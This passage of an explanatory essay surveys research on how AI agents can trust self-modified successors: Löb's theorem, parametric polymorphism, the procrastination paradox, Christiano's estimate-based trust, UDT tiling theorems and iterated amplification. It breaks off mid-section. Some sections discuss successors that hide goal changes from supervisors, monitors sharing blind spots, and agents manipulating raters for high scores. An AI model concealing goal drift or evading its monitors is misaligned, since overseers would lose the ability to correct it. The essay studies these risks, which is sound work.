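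Another drawback is that each successor can prove less than its parent. An example is the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut according to a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but it cannot prove the general statement that covers all heights. If T₀ is Peano arithmetic, T₁ can prove the general statement, because it can show that T₀ proves each case and it has an axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. A successor limited to T₀ would therefore be unable to prove a statement that its parent, working in T₁, could prove.

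This result is awkward for a chain meant to increase capability. A successor might still have faster hardware and a much better method of searching for proofs, and most practical problems do not require the stronger axioms it loses. But it would be unable to prove some theorems that its parent could, and the loss would grow with every step.

### Parametric polymorphism

Benja Fallenstein found a way for every agent in the chain to use the same theory, called parametric polymorphism. The theory, Tκ, has a symbol κ that stands for some natural number, but its axioms do not settle which number. It also has a special axiom for each statement φ:

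If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ is true when κ − 1 replaces κ.

The agents also need a goal that mentions κ. Each agent proves that the dam will be safe for the next κ days, rather than for ever. Suppose that A decides on day 10 whether to let B take over on day 11.

1. B will act only if it has a proof that the dam will be safe through day 11 + κ.
2. If κ > 0, A can conclude that what B has proved is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. The dam will then be safe through day 11 + (κ − 1), which is day 10 + κ.
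3. If κ = 0, A only needs the dam to be safe through day 10, and it can check that directly.

In both cases, the dam will be safe through day 10 + κ, which is exactly the standard A has to meet. B can approve its own successor on day 11 in the same way. The one-day difference between A's deadline and B's offsets the reduction of κ by one, so the agents never have to move to a weaker theory.

Löb's theorem causes no problem here because the special axiom applies only if κ > 0, and Tκ cannot prove that κ > 0. If it could, it could also prove its own consistency.

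An outside observer can show that the theory is sound for every κ, as long as the original axioms are true of the natural numbers. When κ = 0, the special axiom is true because its condition is false. Now suppose that all the axioms are true when κ = n. Then everything the theory proves is also true when κ = n, which makes the special axiom true when κ = n + 1. By induction, the axioms are true for every κ. The observer can therefore conclude that the dam will be safe for any number of days.

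The agent itself cannot reach this conclusion. It proves only that the dam will be safe for κ days. For a statement that does not mention κ, such as "the dam will never fail", the axiom gives it only a conclusion conditional on κ > 0. It is also unclear what κ would represent in the mind of a rational agent, since its only purpose is to make the proof work and it is not a forecast or a planned shutdown date. The technique shows that a chain of agents can keep the same theory for any number of steps, but it is a poor description of how a real agent should think.

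Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used HOL4, a program for checking proofs in higher-order logic, to implement model polymorphism, a related technique for verifying systems that can replace themselves. They first showed how to move from "φ is provable" to φ by constructing a mathematical model of the logic inside itself. To do this, they had to assume that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove its existence. For systems that replace themselves, they had to assume an infinite hierarchy of such sets. Their work brings the idea closer to practical software verification, but only for someone who accepts assumptions that the original logic cannot prove.

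### The procrastination paradox

A theory that is too weak stops an agent from approving safe successors, but too much trust can stop it from doing anything. For example, an agent's only goal might be that someone press a certain button, no matter when. At each moment the agent can press the button or do nothing, in which case it will face the same choice at the next moment with its code unchanged.

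When the agent considers waiting, it reasons that its later self will either press the button or find a proof that waiting longer will still lead to a press. If the agent trusts all such proofs, it concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so waiting is acceptable. But the same reasoning applies at every later moment, so the agent always waits and never presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares show that this is another form of the dam argument. Pressing the button is the fallback, with a utility of 1, and the utility of waiting is whatever the next version of the agent will obtain. If the agent's theory included the statement "whatever T proves is true", the agent could prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing, and it would wait forever.

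*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces the mistake to an infinite sequence of logical systems, one for each agent, in which each system implies that the next is sound. The agents have shown that each can leave pressing the button to the next, but not that any of them ever presses it. The argument has an inductive step but no base case. If the number of moments were finite, the last agent would have nobody to rely on and would press the button. A descending hierarchy has the same effect, because the agent at level 0 cannot justify waiting.

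An agent that uses ZFC and has no special axiom about its own reliability presses the button immediately, because it cannot prove that its later self can be trusted and so cannot prove that waiting is acceptable. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The same inability that stops an agent from building a safe successor also stops it from passing its task on for ever. A good solution to either problem must not bring back the other.

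Parametric polymorphism prevents this kind of delay if the goal is to have the button pressed within κ days. The agent cannot rule out that κ = 0, so it has to press the button today. But for the same reason, it would have to reject any plan that takes until tomorrow, even one certain to succeed. The method works well when the agent must prevent something at every moment, as in keeping a dam safe, but not for a project that takes a known number of days.

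The paradox can arise without formal proofs, because the informal version uses only trust in a successor's reasoning. A system by Christiano and colleagues that replaced proofs with probabilities turned out to have nearly the same problem. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* states the paradox without formal logic, using agents that consult a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device.

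Some researchers doubt that decision problems with infinitely many moments are worth studying, since no real project lasts for ever. A deadline would remove the paradox, and so would a rule that made pressing the button today worth more than pressing it tomorrow. Those who defend studying these problems ask whether a flourishing civilisation could end after some fixed length of time and still be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. Anyone who answers no has a goal without a natural deadline, and the paradox is a real difficulty for an agent pursuing that goal, although most of the tasks people would give it do have deadlines.

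### Trusting a stronger successor

Levels that go up instead of down would suit a chain of increasingly capable agents better, but the simplest version fails. In it, T₀ has an axiom that T₁'s theorems are true, T₁ has one about T₂, and so on without end. All the theories have the same structure, so T₀ can prove that adding 1 to every level mentioned in a T₀ proof turns it into a T₁ proof. T₁ therefore proves whatever T₀ proves. Since T₀ has an axiom that T₁'s theorems are true, it can prove its own reliability, which makes it inconsistent.

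To prevent this, one can make each axiom depend on a condition that holds at every level but that the theory cannot prove for all levels at once. An example is "the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is a standard version of set theory. Peano arithmetic can check this for any particular n, but it cannot prove it for every n, because that would prove ZF consistent. The argument for raising every level by 1 therefore fails. However, the resulting theory also proves that the condition fails at some level, and so that ZF is inconsistent. Agents in such a chain would trust their successors, but they would also accept this statement, which hardly any mathematician believes and which is almost certainly false.

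Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory can prove that the next is reliable, but only for statements of the form "for every time t, a certain property holds up to t", where a computer can check the property for any given t. For example, the property could be that the AI has not destroyed the world. Because the sequence never ends, an agent using these theories can justify an unlimited number of rewrites.

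Fallenstein and Soares extended this approach to agents that add up rewards over time, provided later rewards count for less and the total weight is finite. They rewrote the comparison between an action and the fallback as a statement about every finite stretch of time, which puts it in the required form. They still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

Under this restriction, a parent using these theories can trust a successor's proofs that it will avoid a disaster, but not its proofs that it will complete a task at some unspecified time. "The AI will never destroy the world" has the required form because, if it is false, some finite record of events will show that it is false. "Someone will eventually press the button" lacks that form because no finite period of waiting can refute it. Excluding promises of the second kind avoids the procrastination paradox, and the first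 kind matters more for many safety purposes.

### Long chains and agents that stay the same

Under proof-based trust, the difficulty of a chain depends more on its length than on how much each agent improves on the last. A parent using T₁ can approve a successor using T₀ even if the successor searches for proofs a million times faster, but a chain of 49 steps, each raising capability by 10 per cent, would have to start in T₄₉. If the chain has no fixed end, no starting theory in a descending hierarchy is strong enough. Proof-based trust therefore favours a few large steps, whereas concern about distribution shift favours many small ones.

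Direct design has the same problem, because an agent that keeps the theory T relies on a future self that also uses T, just as A would rely on B. The same is true of the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it finds a proof that doing so is worthwhile.

An unchanging agent could use up a hierarchy faster than a chain of redesigned agents. If it reviewed a ten-year plan every day and dropped one level at each review, it would need more than 3,600 levels. If it dropped one level at each decision, a billion levels would last about 32 years at one decision a second, but less than 17 minutes at a million decisions a second.

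The builders of a fixed agent have the advantage that they can cover all its future selves with a single argument, because they can reason from outside the agent, using a theory stronger than its own. They can use this argument when deciding whether to switch the agent on, although the agent itself cannot use it when deciding whether to leave a task until tomorrow.

The builders of a chain could try to pass this advantage on by letting every agent build any successor that has the same goal, theory and verifier, without requiring a proof that the successor is safe. From outside, they could show that every agent in the chain would act only on proofs in T. The successors could have better hardware or better suggesters, which could be a large improvement. A language model can already propose a change to a program with a proof that the change preserves certain properties, while a small trusted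 checker decides whether to accept it.

Such permission limits flexibility, because no agent could adopt a better logic or a different way of making decisions. It also makes self-modification a special case with its own rule, whereas in the original model it is an action like any other. If the agent wanted to build a machine that reasoned in an unfamiliar way, or hand part of its work to an agent designed by someone else, it would again need a proof. The permission also does not prevent procrastination if agents may freely pass a task to their successors, so the builders would have to address that separately.

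A more basic objection is that people revise their beliefs and habits without proving that their future selves will be reliable, so an AI may not need proof either. One defender of the research replied by imagining a human mind that runs on a computer and modifies itself a billion times. The defender argued that ordinary human reasoning could not give enough confidence in each change, so the person would end up with very different values, stop working, or make far fewer changes. The arithmetic supports part of this reply. For a billion independent changes to have a 90 per cent chance of all succeeding, each could have no more than about a one in ten billion chance of failing.

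A good general argument might cover millions of similar changes at once, so that figure does not show that every change needs its own formal proof. Whether a merely probable argument would be enough depends on what an agent should require before it trusts a successor, and the proof-based model assumes that it should require proof.

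## Trust by estimate instead of proof

An agent that cannot prove its successor reliable can still estimate how much good the successor will do. Paul Christiano argues in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* (Arbital) that such an estimate is enough. He doubts that self-improvement is an especially important problem for AI safety, and he would leave most of it to the first agent that reasons as well as people do.

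### The successor's worth as a quantity

Christiano considers an agent A that shares its designers' goals, which a utility function U describes. A also reasons as well as its designers, so its estimate of any quantity, empirical or mathematical, is as good as theirs. When A weighs an outcome that includes another agent, B, which might be a new design or A itself after further observations, it needs to estimate E(U | B exists), the utility it expects if B exists. This is an unknown quantity like any other, and nobody with human abilities could predict whether A's estimate will be too high or too low. If B also pursues U, A will recognise that B's existence tends to be good.

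Suppose the dam's controller, A, assigns a value of 0 to holding the gates, 10 to a correct decision to lower the reservoir, and −1,000 to a disastrous decision. If A thinks B will decide correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and disastrously otherwise, B's expected value is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 9, so A builds it. At 99 per cent, the expected value is −0.1, so A refuses. A doesn't have to believe that everything B concludes is true in either case.

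On this view, trusting a successor is a special case of making decisions under logical uncertainty, where an agent is unsure of facts that follow from what it already knows because it hasn't worked them out. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they haven't, people can safely delegate it to a human-level agent. Another critic of the proof-based research suggested delegating even earlier, by building a limited AI below human level to help work out the theory.

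The argument assumes the base case, that A shares its designers' goals. If it doesn't, A can estimate B's worth accurately and still approve a successor that people would reject. A must also be accurate when judging successors in particular, which is a specialised skill. Salib expects most self-improving AIs to fear their successors, but allows that some might be able to improve themselves without being able to recognise the risk.

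Even unbiased estimates can mislead an agent that chooses among many designs. Suppose ten designs are each worth 100, and A's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 115 on average, so A will overestimate the design it picks. A careful statistician would correct for this, but people often forget to, and an agent that reasons only as well as people might too.

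### Ten steps or a billion

In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Muehlhauser (2013) asked Fallenstein why an AI that reasons with probabilities would need formal logic. Fallenstein expected such an AI to rewrite itself billions of times. Its goals would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving if each rewrite had less than a 1 in 100 billion chance of going wrong. Machine-checked proof is the only known way to become that confident of anything.

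Fallenstein wanted the AI to prove how its programs behave on an ideal computer, then use probabilities and error correction to deal with real hardware, where a cosmic ray can flip a transistor. The AI could trust an image-processing method because it had worked before, as mistakes there are recoverable, but it could not rely on past success for the code that checks whether later rewrites keep its goals.

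Christiano thinks "billions" is far too high a count of the changes that matter. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each, which is modest for a significant change to software, multiply efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8. By then the agent is so much better at design that it has made the earlier work on its safety obsolete, so he would count tens of changes at most. Over ten steps, each step can fail about once in 1,000 times and still leave a 99 per cent chance of overall success. That is 100 million times the failure rate Fallenstein's figure allows. Even a thousandfold improvement would take only 27 steps of this size, and a millionfold improvement 53.

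An AI might find its improvements in much smaller pieces, but it can save them up and install them together. While it waits for a package worth 30 per cent, it runs at no less than 1/1.3, or 77 per cent, of the speed it would have had if it had installed each improvement immediately. If the improvements arrive at an even rate, the average loss is about 13 per cent.

Christiano adds that the risk of a package can't be calculated as if each of its parts could fail independently. A software release may contain thousands of small changes, and related changes tend to fail together. Many changes, such as replacing a sorting routine with a faster one that returns the same results, also have little to do with goals.

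Christiano's count describes major redesigns more convincingly than Fallenstein's, but it does not limit the length of the whole chain, because the agent that results from ten steps will go on to build others. He answers that agents better at the work than people will carry out those later steps, so people gain little by preparing for them now. This is a good reason for people to concentrate on the early steps, but the whole chain is safe only if the risk of each step falls quickly enough as the designers become more capable.

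Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested using martingales to tolerate some risk at every step of a very long chain. A martingale is a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. Suppose a non-negative number measures how far an agent's goals have drifted, and no step raises its expected value. If the number starts at 0.01, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most 1 per cent, no matter how many steps follow. Fallenstein accepted that this allows slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but thought most steps would still require extremely high confidence. Someone would also have to show that the expected drift does not rise, even in steps taken by agents not yet designed.

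### Whether informal reasoning can be good enough

The defender of proof who imagined a mind modifying itself a billion times agreed that Löb's theorem does not limit ordinary human reasoning, and doubted only that it is reliable enough for a long chain. A critic with experience in program verification replied that some other form of reasoning, closer to human thought than to logic, probably avoids Löb's theorem and is safe enough. The defender thought this possible but asked how anyone would find it, since AI research is unlikely to find a safe form by accident unless nearly every form is safe.

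MIRI argues that any reasoner, however informal, needs some account of why it should rely on its successor's reasoning. In comments on a review of its research published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, it said the argument applies even if AI systems are no more like theorem-provers than people are.

Human experience is weak evidence about how large self-modifications would affect an agent's values, because people who keep roughly the same values have not changed the machinery that produces them. In the interview, Muehlhauser described his change from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, which greatly altered how he handled evidence but left his brain's learning algorithm as it was. Fallenstein observed that people may take up or abandon environmentalism, but they do not come to believe that every tool must be triangular. Redesigning the brain could produce values as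 strange as that.

Fallenstein argued that an AI cannot check an early rewrite of itself by running a large experiment, because the experiment would have to show what happens after its descendants have become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. The AI can't simulate that unless it already has the resources those descendants would have.

The critic from program verification proposed instead choosing successors that are easy to analyse. An analyst could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list every transition between groups that a successor might cause, and check the list mechanically. The defender replied that this works when the analyst can describe the program's behaviour, but the first agent in a chain creates a program that creates another, and so on, until one of them builds machines from whatever material it finds. The first agent can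 judge those later programs only in general terms.

An estimate can be general in the same way. A can judge B's design skill, goals and caution, and use them to predict how good B's own successors are likely to be. But nobody has a long record of such predictions to check A's accuracy against, which is the best argument for wanting more than an estimate.

A proof can make someone almost certain that a program has a formally stated property, but not that the property is the one people wanted. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the designers stated their goal wrongly, no proof about the program can reduce the total risk to one in 100 billion.

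Muehlhauser also objected that formal verification scales badly, because it takes a lot of computation and people must spend many hours writing a correct specification. Fallenstein expected future AIs to find such work easy, especially if designers built them to represent their reasons for trusting a program in a form close to a proof. Even if they do, people would still have to decide what the AIs should prove.

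### Errors that conceal themselves

Christiano agrees that ordinary testing can miss some errors. He worries most about self-concealing errors, which slightly change an agent's goals and so give it a reason to hide the change. He thinks these errors should be much easier to avoid than errors in general, because the program must keep behaving almost exactly as intended while pursuing something else.

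Christiano's main safeguard is for earlier versions of a system to monitor later ones. If a change brings only a small gain, the old version is nearly as capable as the new one, so it can evaluate the new version's arguments and finished work. Designers can also add several different supervisory systems, which he thinks an unexpected situation is unlikely to defeat all at once. A deceptive successor would need to calculate when deception was worthwhile, and its supervisors could look for that calculation.

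These safeguards depend on failures being visible and independent. If three supervisors each miss 10 per cent of bad successors and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one in 1,000, but if they share the same blind spot, they will miss one in ten. Finding the calculation that leads to deception also requires understanding how the successor reasons, which is hard for a large neural network.

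Testing can leave hidden faults slightly more common among the designs that remain. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidate successors are sound, 99 have visible faults and one has a hidden fault. Tests remove the 99, so the share with a hidden fault rises from one in 1,000 to one in 901. Over ten steps, the total risk is about 1.1 per cent, which is tolerable, but this figure depends entirely on hidden faults being as rare as Christiano believes.

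Two of Christiano's other arguments support that belief. He argues that bugs are hardest to avoid in computer security, because attackers search for the unlikely situations that trigger them, and AI design usually involves no attacker. For example, a program that writes past the end of its allotted memory seldom changes in a subtle way unless somebody has arranged for it to. He also admits that many aligned agents may have designs very similar to those of agents that are not aligned, but he answers that designers can choose an agent for which the most similar designs either do not work or are obviously malign.

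The first argument is sound for accidental errors, but a successor with the wrong goals can itself become the attacker. The second describes a good design without showing how to find one. The dispute therefore depends mostly on whether hidden errors are rare. If one undetected error is enough to cause failure, the number of steps matters much less, because the successor with that error will choose all the later successors.

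A cautious agent might recognise the danger and refuse to take risky steps. Christiano does not regard this as a failure of judgement, because an agent with good estimates and the right goals will balance reliability and speed correctly. However, less careful competitors could move ahead. Research done in advance could reduce the delay, and Christiano and Fallenstein disagree mainly about when to do it, rather than whether somebody must. Christiano thinks that an agent able to assess reliability as well as people can do this research when it becomes necessary, while Fallenstein feared that there would not be enough time left by then.

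### Standards of reasoning that successors inherit

An agent's designers decide, at least implicitly, which kinds of reasoning it accepts as valid. If they leave out an important kind, the first agent will regard that reasoning as a mistake and design successors that also reject it, so delegation would make the fault permanent. This could produce an agent that reasons effectively about the world but cannot reason about its own behaviour.

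Christiano answers that an agent interested in correct predictions will tend to adopt any pattern of reasoning that produces them. If the designers left out mathematical induction, the agent would notice that general formulas reached by induction passed every check it made, and could come to treat induction as good evidence, just as it might accept a law of physics. Christiano suspects that people acquired their standards of reasoning in a similar way, since they have debated the rules of logic and mathematics and revised them to fit the facts. If human brains have built-in rules, natural selection produced them without using logic.

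This reply is persuasive for standards that affect predictions an agent can test. It is less persuasive for standards about values, such as how to weigh the interests of people who do not yet exist, because no observation shows that such a standard is mistaken. An agent that dismissed very small chances of catastrophe might also see no sign of its error for a long time. Its successors could inherit the attitude and predict very accurately until the catastrophe occurred.

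Christiano applies the same empirical view to self-trust. People trust themselves to the extent that they have proved trustworthy in the past, rather than taking it as an axiom that their beliefs are true. An agent could treat its future judgements like those of a wise colleague, as strong evidence that further information can outweigh. On this view, a formal justification for building successors is useful only if it improves the agent's predictions.

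### Why Löb's theorem does not bind an agent that uses probabilities

Trusting a successor by estimate has a mathematical counterpart. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The usual derivation of the theorem relies on the fact that a proof of L and a proof of "if L, then φ" always yield a proof of φ. But an agent that is 99 per cent sure of each premise can conclude only that φ is at least 98 per cent likely. If one replaces "T proves" with "the agent is at least 99 per cent sure" throughout the derivation, its second line no longer follows.

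An agent that maximises expected utility also does not need the statement that caused the obstacle, "whatever my successor proves is true". It only needs to compare the average result of letting the successor act with the average result of the alternatives.

Self-reference still causes difficulties. Fallenstein pointed out that arguments like Löb's also apply to simple ways of reasoning with probabilities. Let X be the sentence "this agent gives X a probability below 50 per cent", and suppose the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly. Then it has no stable probability for X. If it gives X less than 50 per cent, it knows that X is true and should be certain of it. If it gives X 50 per cent or more, it knows that X is false and should give it a probability of zero.

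In the Arbital essay, Christiano does not find such cases especially troubling, because an agent that learns it gave X a probability of 49 per cent has learned something new and can change its mind on that basis. This seems a reasonable account of how people respond to puzzles about their own beliefs, but it leaves open what formal system would let an agent reason this way.

### Updateless decision theory

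Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under UDT, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. It therefore compares actions by their expected utility under its original beliefs, called its prior, rather than under beliefs updated on what it has observed.

A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows the difference. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain ½ × $100 − ½ × $10, or $45, while one that would refuse can expect nothing. But after the coin lands heads, an agent that updates its beliefs sees only a loss of $10 and refuses.

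Before the toss, such an agent would benefit from rewriting itself into one that pays, so its way of making decisions does not tile. A UDT agent already pays, so it doesn't need the rewrite. This makes UDT a natural candidate for a tiling theorem, although Demski and colleagues knew of none published before theirs.

### The tiling results

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it can. The two can be the same agent at different times, or a person and an AI, either of which can trust the other. A person's trust in an AI is part of the alignment problem. An AI's trust in people is a form of corrigibility, because an AI that trusts them will not interfere with their decision to shut it down.

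In the model, a policy lists the action an agent takes after each possible observation, and the agent's memories count as part of the observation. Some actions modify the policy by setting the agent's response to another observation. Each of these actions has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a robot that can alter its own circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so.

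The simplest result concerns UDT 1.1, a version that chooses its whole policy at once. The result assumes policy fairness, meaning that a policy's utility depends only on the behaviour it finally produces. An environment may punish an agent for walking east, but not for being written in a particular programming language. Any policy that includes self-modification has the same final behaviour as some policy without it, so the two are equally good. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

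This result does little to explain trust, because the agent decides everything in advance with one calculation and has no later decision to trust. It also conflicts with the Vingean principle that an agent cannot predict a smarter successor in detail. In UDT 1.0, a more realistic version, the agent chooses its response to one observation at a time and can be uncertain about its other responses.

That uncertainty can cause UDT 1.0 to make coordination mistakes. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions and cannot remember the first when it reaches the second. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to pressing red on the other occasion, the expected payoff is $10(1 − q) for green and $5q for red. When q is above two-thirds, it presses red, even though pressing green twice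 would earn more, so it has a reason to rewrite itself.

One theorem for UDT 1.0 rules out these cases by assuming policy coordination, which means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must judge each action in that policy to be at least as good as its own action in the same situation. Suppose the agent strictly prefers to modify itself. Policy fairness implies that an equally good policy produces the same behaviour without modification. Policy coordination then requires the agent to judge that policy's action to be at least as good as the modification, which contradicts its preference. Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because it assumes that the agent has a good opinion of its own decisions.

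Their strongest result replaces policy coordination with assumptions about how the agent reasons. Suppose that the dam's controller can rewire itself today so that it will hold the gates if tomorrow's report predicts a storm. Call this modification m, its harmless counterpart m′, and the forced response h. Write V(a) for the utility the agent expects from taking action a today, and V(a, b) for the utility it expects if it also responds with b to a storm report tomorrow. An ordinary action is one that modifies nothing. The theorem has five assumptions:

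- Limited self-modification: a modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is itself an ordinary action.
- Fine-grained fairness: forcing a response has the same value as appearing to force it when the agent would have responded that way anyway.
- Faith in joint argmax: the agent expects at least as much from "tomorrow's part of the best pair of actions", described only in those words, as from the best pair it can name.
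- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the response which looks best tomorrow is also tomorrow's part of the best pair.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that tomorrow it will choose whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, although it need not know what that will be.

The proof shows that some ordinary action is at least as good as m:

1. V(m) = V(m′, h), by fine-grained fairness. Limited self-modification ensures that h is the only response to consider.
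2. V(m′, h) is no greater than the highest value of V(a, h) for any ordinary action a, because m′ is an ordinary action.
3. That value is no greater than the highest value of V(a, b) for any ordinary a and any response b, because h is one of the possible responses.
4. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least as much from the best ordinary action today combined with "tomorrow's part of the best pair".
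5. By action coordination, it can replace "tomorrow's part of the best pair" with "the response that UDT 1.0 recommends tomorrow" without changing the value.
6. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the agent is already certain that it will follow this recommendation, so assuming it adds nothing. The value in line 5 is simply the highest V(a) for any ordinary action a.

The agent therefore has no reason to rewire itself, even though it does not know how it will respond to the storm report. It bases its trust on a general description of how it will decide, as the Vingean principle requires.

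An earlier version of the theorem has a simpler proof but a stronger coordination assumption, that learning one response never changes the best choice elsewhere. The two-button example violates this assumption even when the agent expects to press green, because learning that it had pressed red on the other occasion would make red the better choice. The main theorem can allow that case because green is then both the best choice on its own and part of the best pair.

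### What the results leave out

The proof relies heavily on faith in joint argmax, the assumption that the agent values its future choice at least as highly as if it had already identified the best option. Suppose the controller has estimated that lowering the reservoir in a storm is worth 80, but expects only 70 from whatever it will decide tomorrow, because it suspects that its later calculation may contain a mistake. It would then prefer to commit to a response today. The assumption rules out this case. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and they consider it close to a violation of the Vingean principle. Christiano's argument depends on a similar premise, that the agent does not systematically undervalue its successor.

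The limit on self-modification is also severe. Replacing a learning algorithm affects every later decision, so it is very different from rewriting one response. Demski and colleagues expect that others can relax the limit considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn. An agent that changes itself permanently never sees all the consequences, so it cannot learn from experience whether the change was good.

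The proof also needs probabilities about the agent's own probabilities. Christiano and colleagues have a framework that makes this consistent, but no real computer could carry out its calculations. A realistic theorem would have to apply to an agent that has not finished thinking. Demski and colleagues propose starting from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. These probabilities are hard for a bettor with limited computing power to exploit, and they improve as the agent keeps thinking.

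UDT does not fit this method easily, because it relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, which can be almost arbitrary in logical induction. An agent that always did what its earliest self would have wanted might commit itself to nonsense. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as if it had updated its beliefs whenever that is advantageous, but they do not yet know how to specify this for knowledge gained by thinking. In the original theory, an observation is something definite, such as a weather report. When an agent learns by calculation, its whole set of beliefs shifts, and it is unclear what counts as the observation.

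Trusting a successor is also harder when it knows more than the agent. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences at any time, though the number grows as it runs. A sentence describing all its beliefs tomorrow would be longer than any sentence it assigns a probability to today, so it cannot list the possible states of its later self and weigh them.

Sam Eisenstat proposed a partial solution: the agent gives probabilities to rounded descriptions of its future beliefs and defers to those beliefs. If it learned that tomorrow it would give φ a probability of 90 per cent, it would give φ that probability today. Its present probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have tomorrow. If it thinks 90 per cent and 30 per cent are equally likely, it should give φ 60 per cent today. But an agent certain that its beliefs would never change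 would also satisfy this rule, so the rule does not ensure that the agent expects to learn anything. Demski and colleagues therefore regard the solution as incomplete and offer only conjectures about what else a tiling theorem would need.

Even a complete solution of this kind would cover only a later self whose beliefs the agent can describe in its own language. A successor might use concepts the agent lacks, or notice possibilities missing from the agent's list of observations. The theorems also assume that both agents have the same utility function and prior, so they do not help the first agent find out whether a newly trained successor shares its goals. They would apply equally to an agent whose designers regretted its goals.

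The results offer some support for the hope that a powerful agent designed directly could have no reason to replace its own decision procedure. They are less useful for a chain of successors, where an agent has to recognise that a different agent would be better and have grounds to trust it.

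## Iterated amplification: building each agent from many copies of the last

An agent that approves a successor usually has to judge something more capable than itself. Paul Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, tries to reverse this. Many copies of the current agent work together under a person's direction, and this group trains the next agent. The group is slower than the agent it trains but should be more capable, so every new agent would have an overseer able to understand its work.

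Training a machine learning system requires some signal of how well it is doing, and the proposal addresses tasks where that signal is hard to get. In Go, a program can check who won, and in image recognition, people can supply the correct answers. Neither method works for designing a city's transit system, because no single person can judge a design well and its results take years to appear. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe such tasks as "beyond human scale". Developers could instead use an easily collected measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but an agent that maximises it might learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

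*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises Christiano's scheme, describes a trade-off between safety and ability. An agent that closely imitates a person is less likely to do something its designers would reject, but it cannot do much that the person can't. If the agent is instead free to find its own way to a high reward, it may far exceed people, but it will also exploit any flaw in how its designers measured the reward. Christiano wants to reach superhuman ability using only the safer, imitative kind of training.

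### The procedure

Write H for the person and Aₙ for the agent after n rounds. The whole scheme is then

A₀ = Distil(H)

Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

In amplification, a person, H, receives a hard question, breaks it into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of the current agent, Aₙ, and combines the answers. In distillation, training produces a new agent that imitates the group's final answers on its own. H directs the group in every round, and only the agents improve.

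AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, works in a similar way. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search procedure runs the network many times to look further ahead and choose a better move. Training then adjusts the network to predict what the search would choose, which makes the next search stronger. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who won, iterated amplification has no outside standard, so the agent has to learn what counts as a good answer from how H divides questions and combines the results.

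The work behind each answer grows exponentially. If H always consults ten copies, A₀ imitates one person, A₁ imitates the work of 11 people, and A₂ imitates the work of 111. A₆ imitates the work of more than 1.1 million people, although it is a single model that answers directly.

### Two rounds on a transit plan

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the method with the example of comparing two transit designs. Suppose a city has to choose between a tram line and a bus network, and H is a transport planner. A₀ has learned to answer questions that H could answer in a few minutes, such as what a similar tram line cost to build.

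In the first round, H works on one part of the problem, the total cost of each design. H asks copies of A₀ to estimate the cost of construction, thirty years of maintenance and disruption to the city. For the tram, they estimate 800 million, 300 million and 100 million, which H adds up to 1.2 billion. For the buses, they estimate 300 million, 600 million and 50 million, for a total of 950 million. H and copies of A₀ answer other questions of this size in the same way, such as which passengers each design would serve badly. A₁ then learns from many such questions and answers until it can compare the costs of two designs immediately.

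In the second round, H considers which design the city should build. H asks copies of A₁ to compare the designs' costs and usefulness and to look for serious risks. They report that the buses are 250 million cheaper and would reach three districts that have no service, while the tram would carry 10,000 more passengers a day. H still has to make a value judgement about how much the three districts matter. A₂ learns to answer the whole question at once and, if training goes well, to weigh the districts as H would.

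The subquestions are needed only to produce training data. A₂ may reach its answer by a completely different method. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. However, A₂'s answer comes without the intermediate reports that H could have read. An overseer can run the slower group on the same question and compare the answers, but only for a small share of the questions.

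### What has to hold in every round

Amplification has to make a group of copies more capable than a single copy. The improvement can be small (Christiano and colleagues would accept ten agents that together perform only 10 per cent better than one), but training must preserve some of it. If each group is 10 per cent better than its members and training keeps 95 per cent of the group's ability, each round makes the agents 4.5 per cent more capable, and a hundredfold improvement takes 105 rounds. If training keeps only 90 per cent, the agents get worse.

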